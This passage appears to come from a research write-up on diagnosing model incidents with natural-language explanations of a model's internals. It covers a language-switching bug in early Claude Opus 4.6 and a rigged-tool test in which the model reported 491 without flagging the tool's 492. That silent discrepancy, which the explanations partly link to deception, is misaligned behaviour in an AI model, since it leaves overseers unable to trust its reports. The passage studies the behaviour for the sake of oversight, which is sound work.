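Diagnosing an incident requires finding its cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian to a message containing the word "vodka", but the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before that word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some of the training data had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found data like this. They got the hypothesis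 from the NLA's explanations and the evidence for it from the changed prompt and the training data.

In another incident, the researchers had rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's text referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Its explanations at earlier tokens suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also indicated that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's result. An overseer who took deception to be the cause might try to train away an intention to mislead, when the more likely fault is that the model favors its own arithmetic over the tool's. A direct test would be to suppress the earlier answer inside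 the model and see whether it then reports 492.
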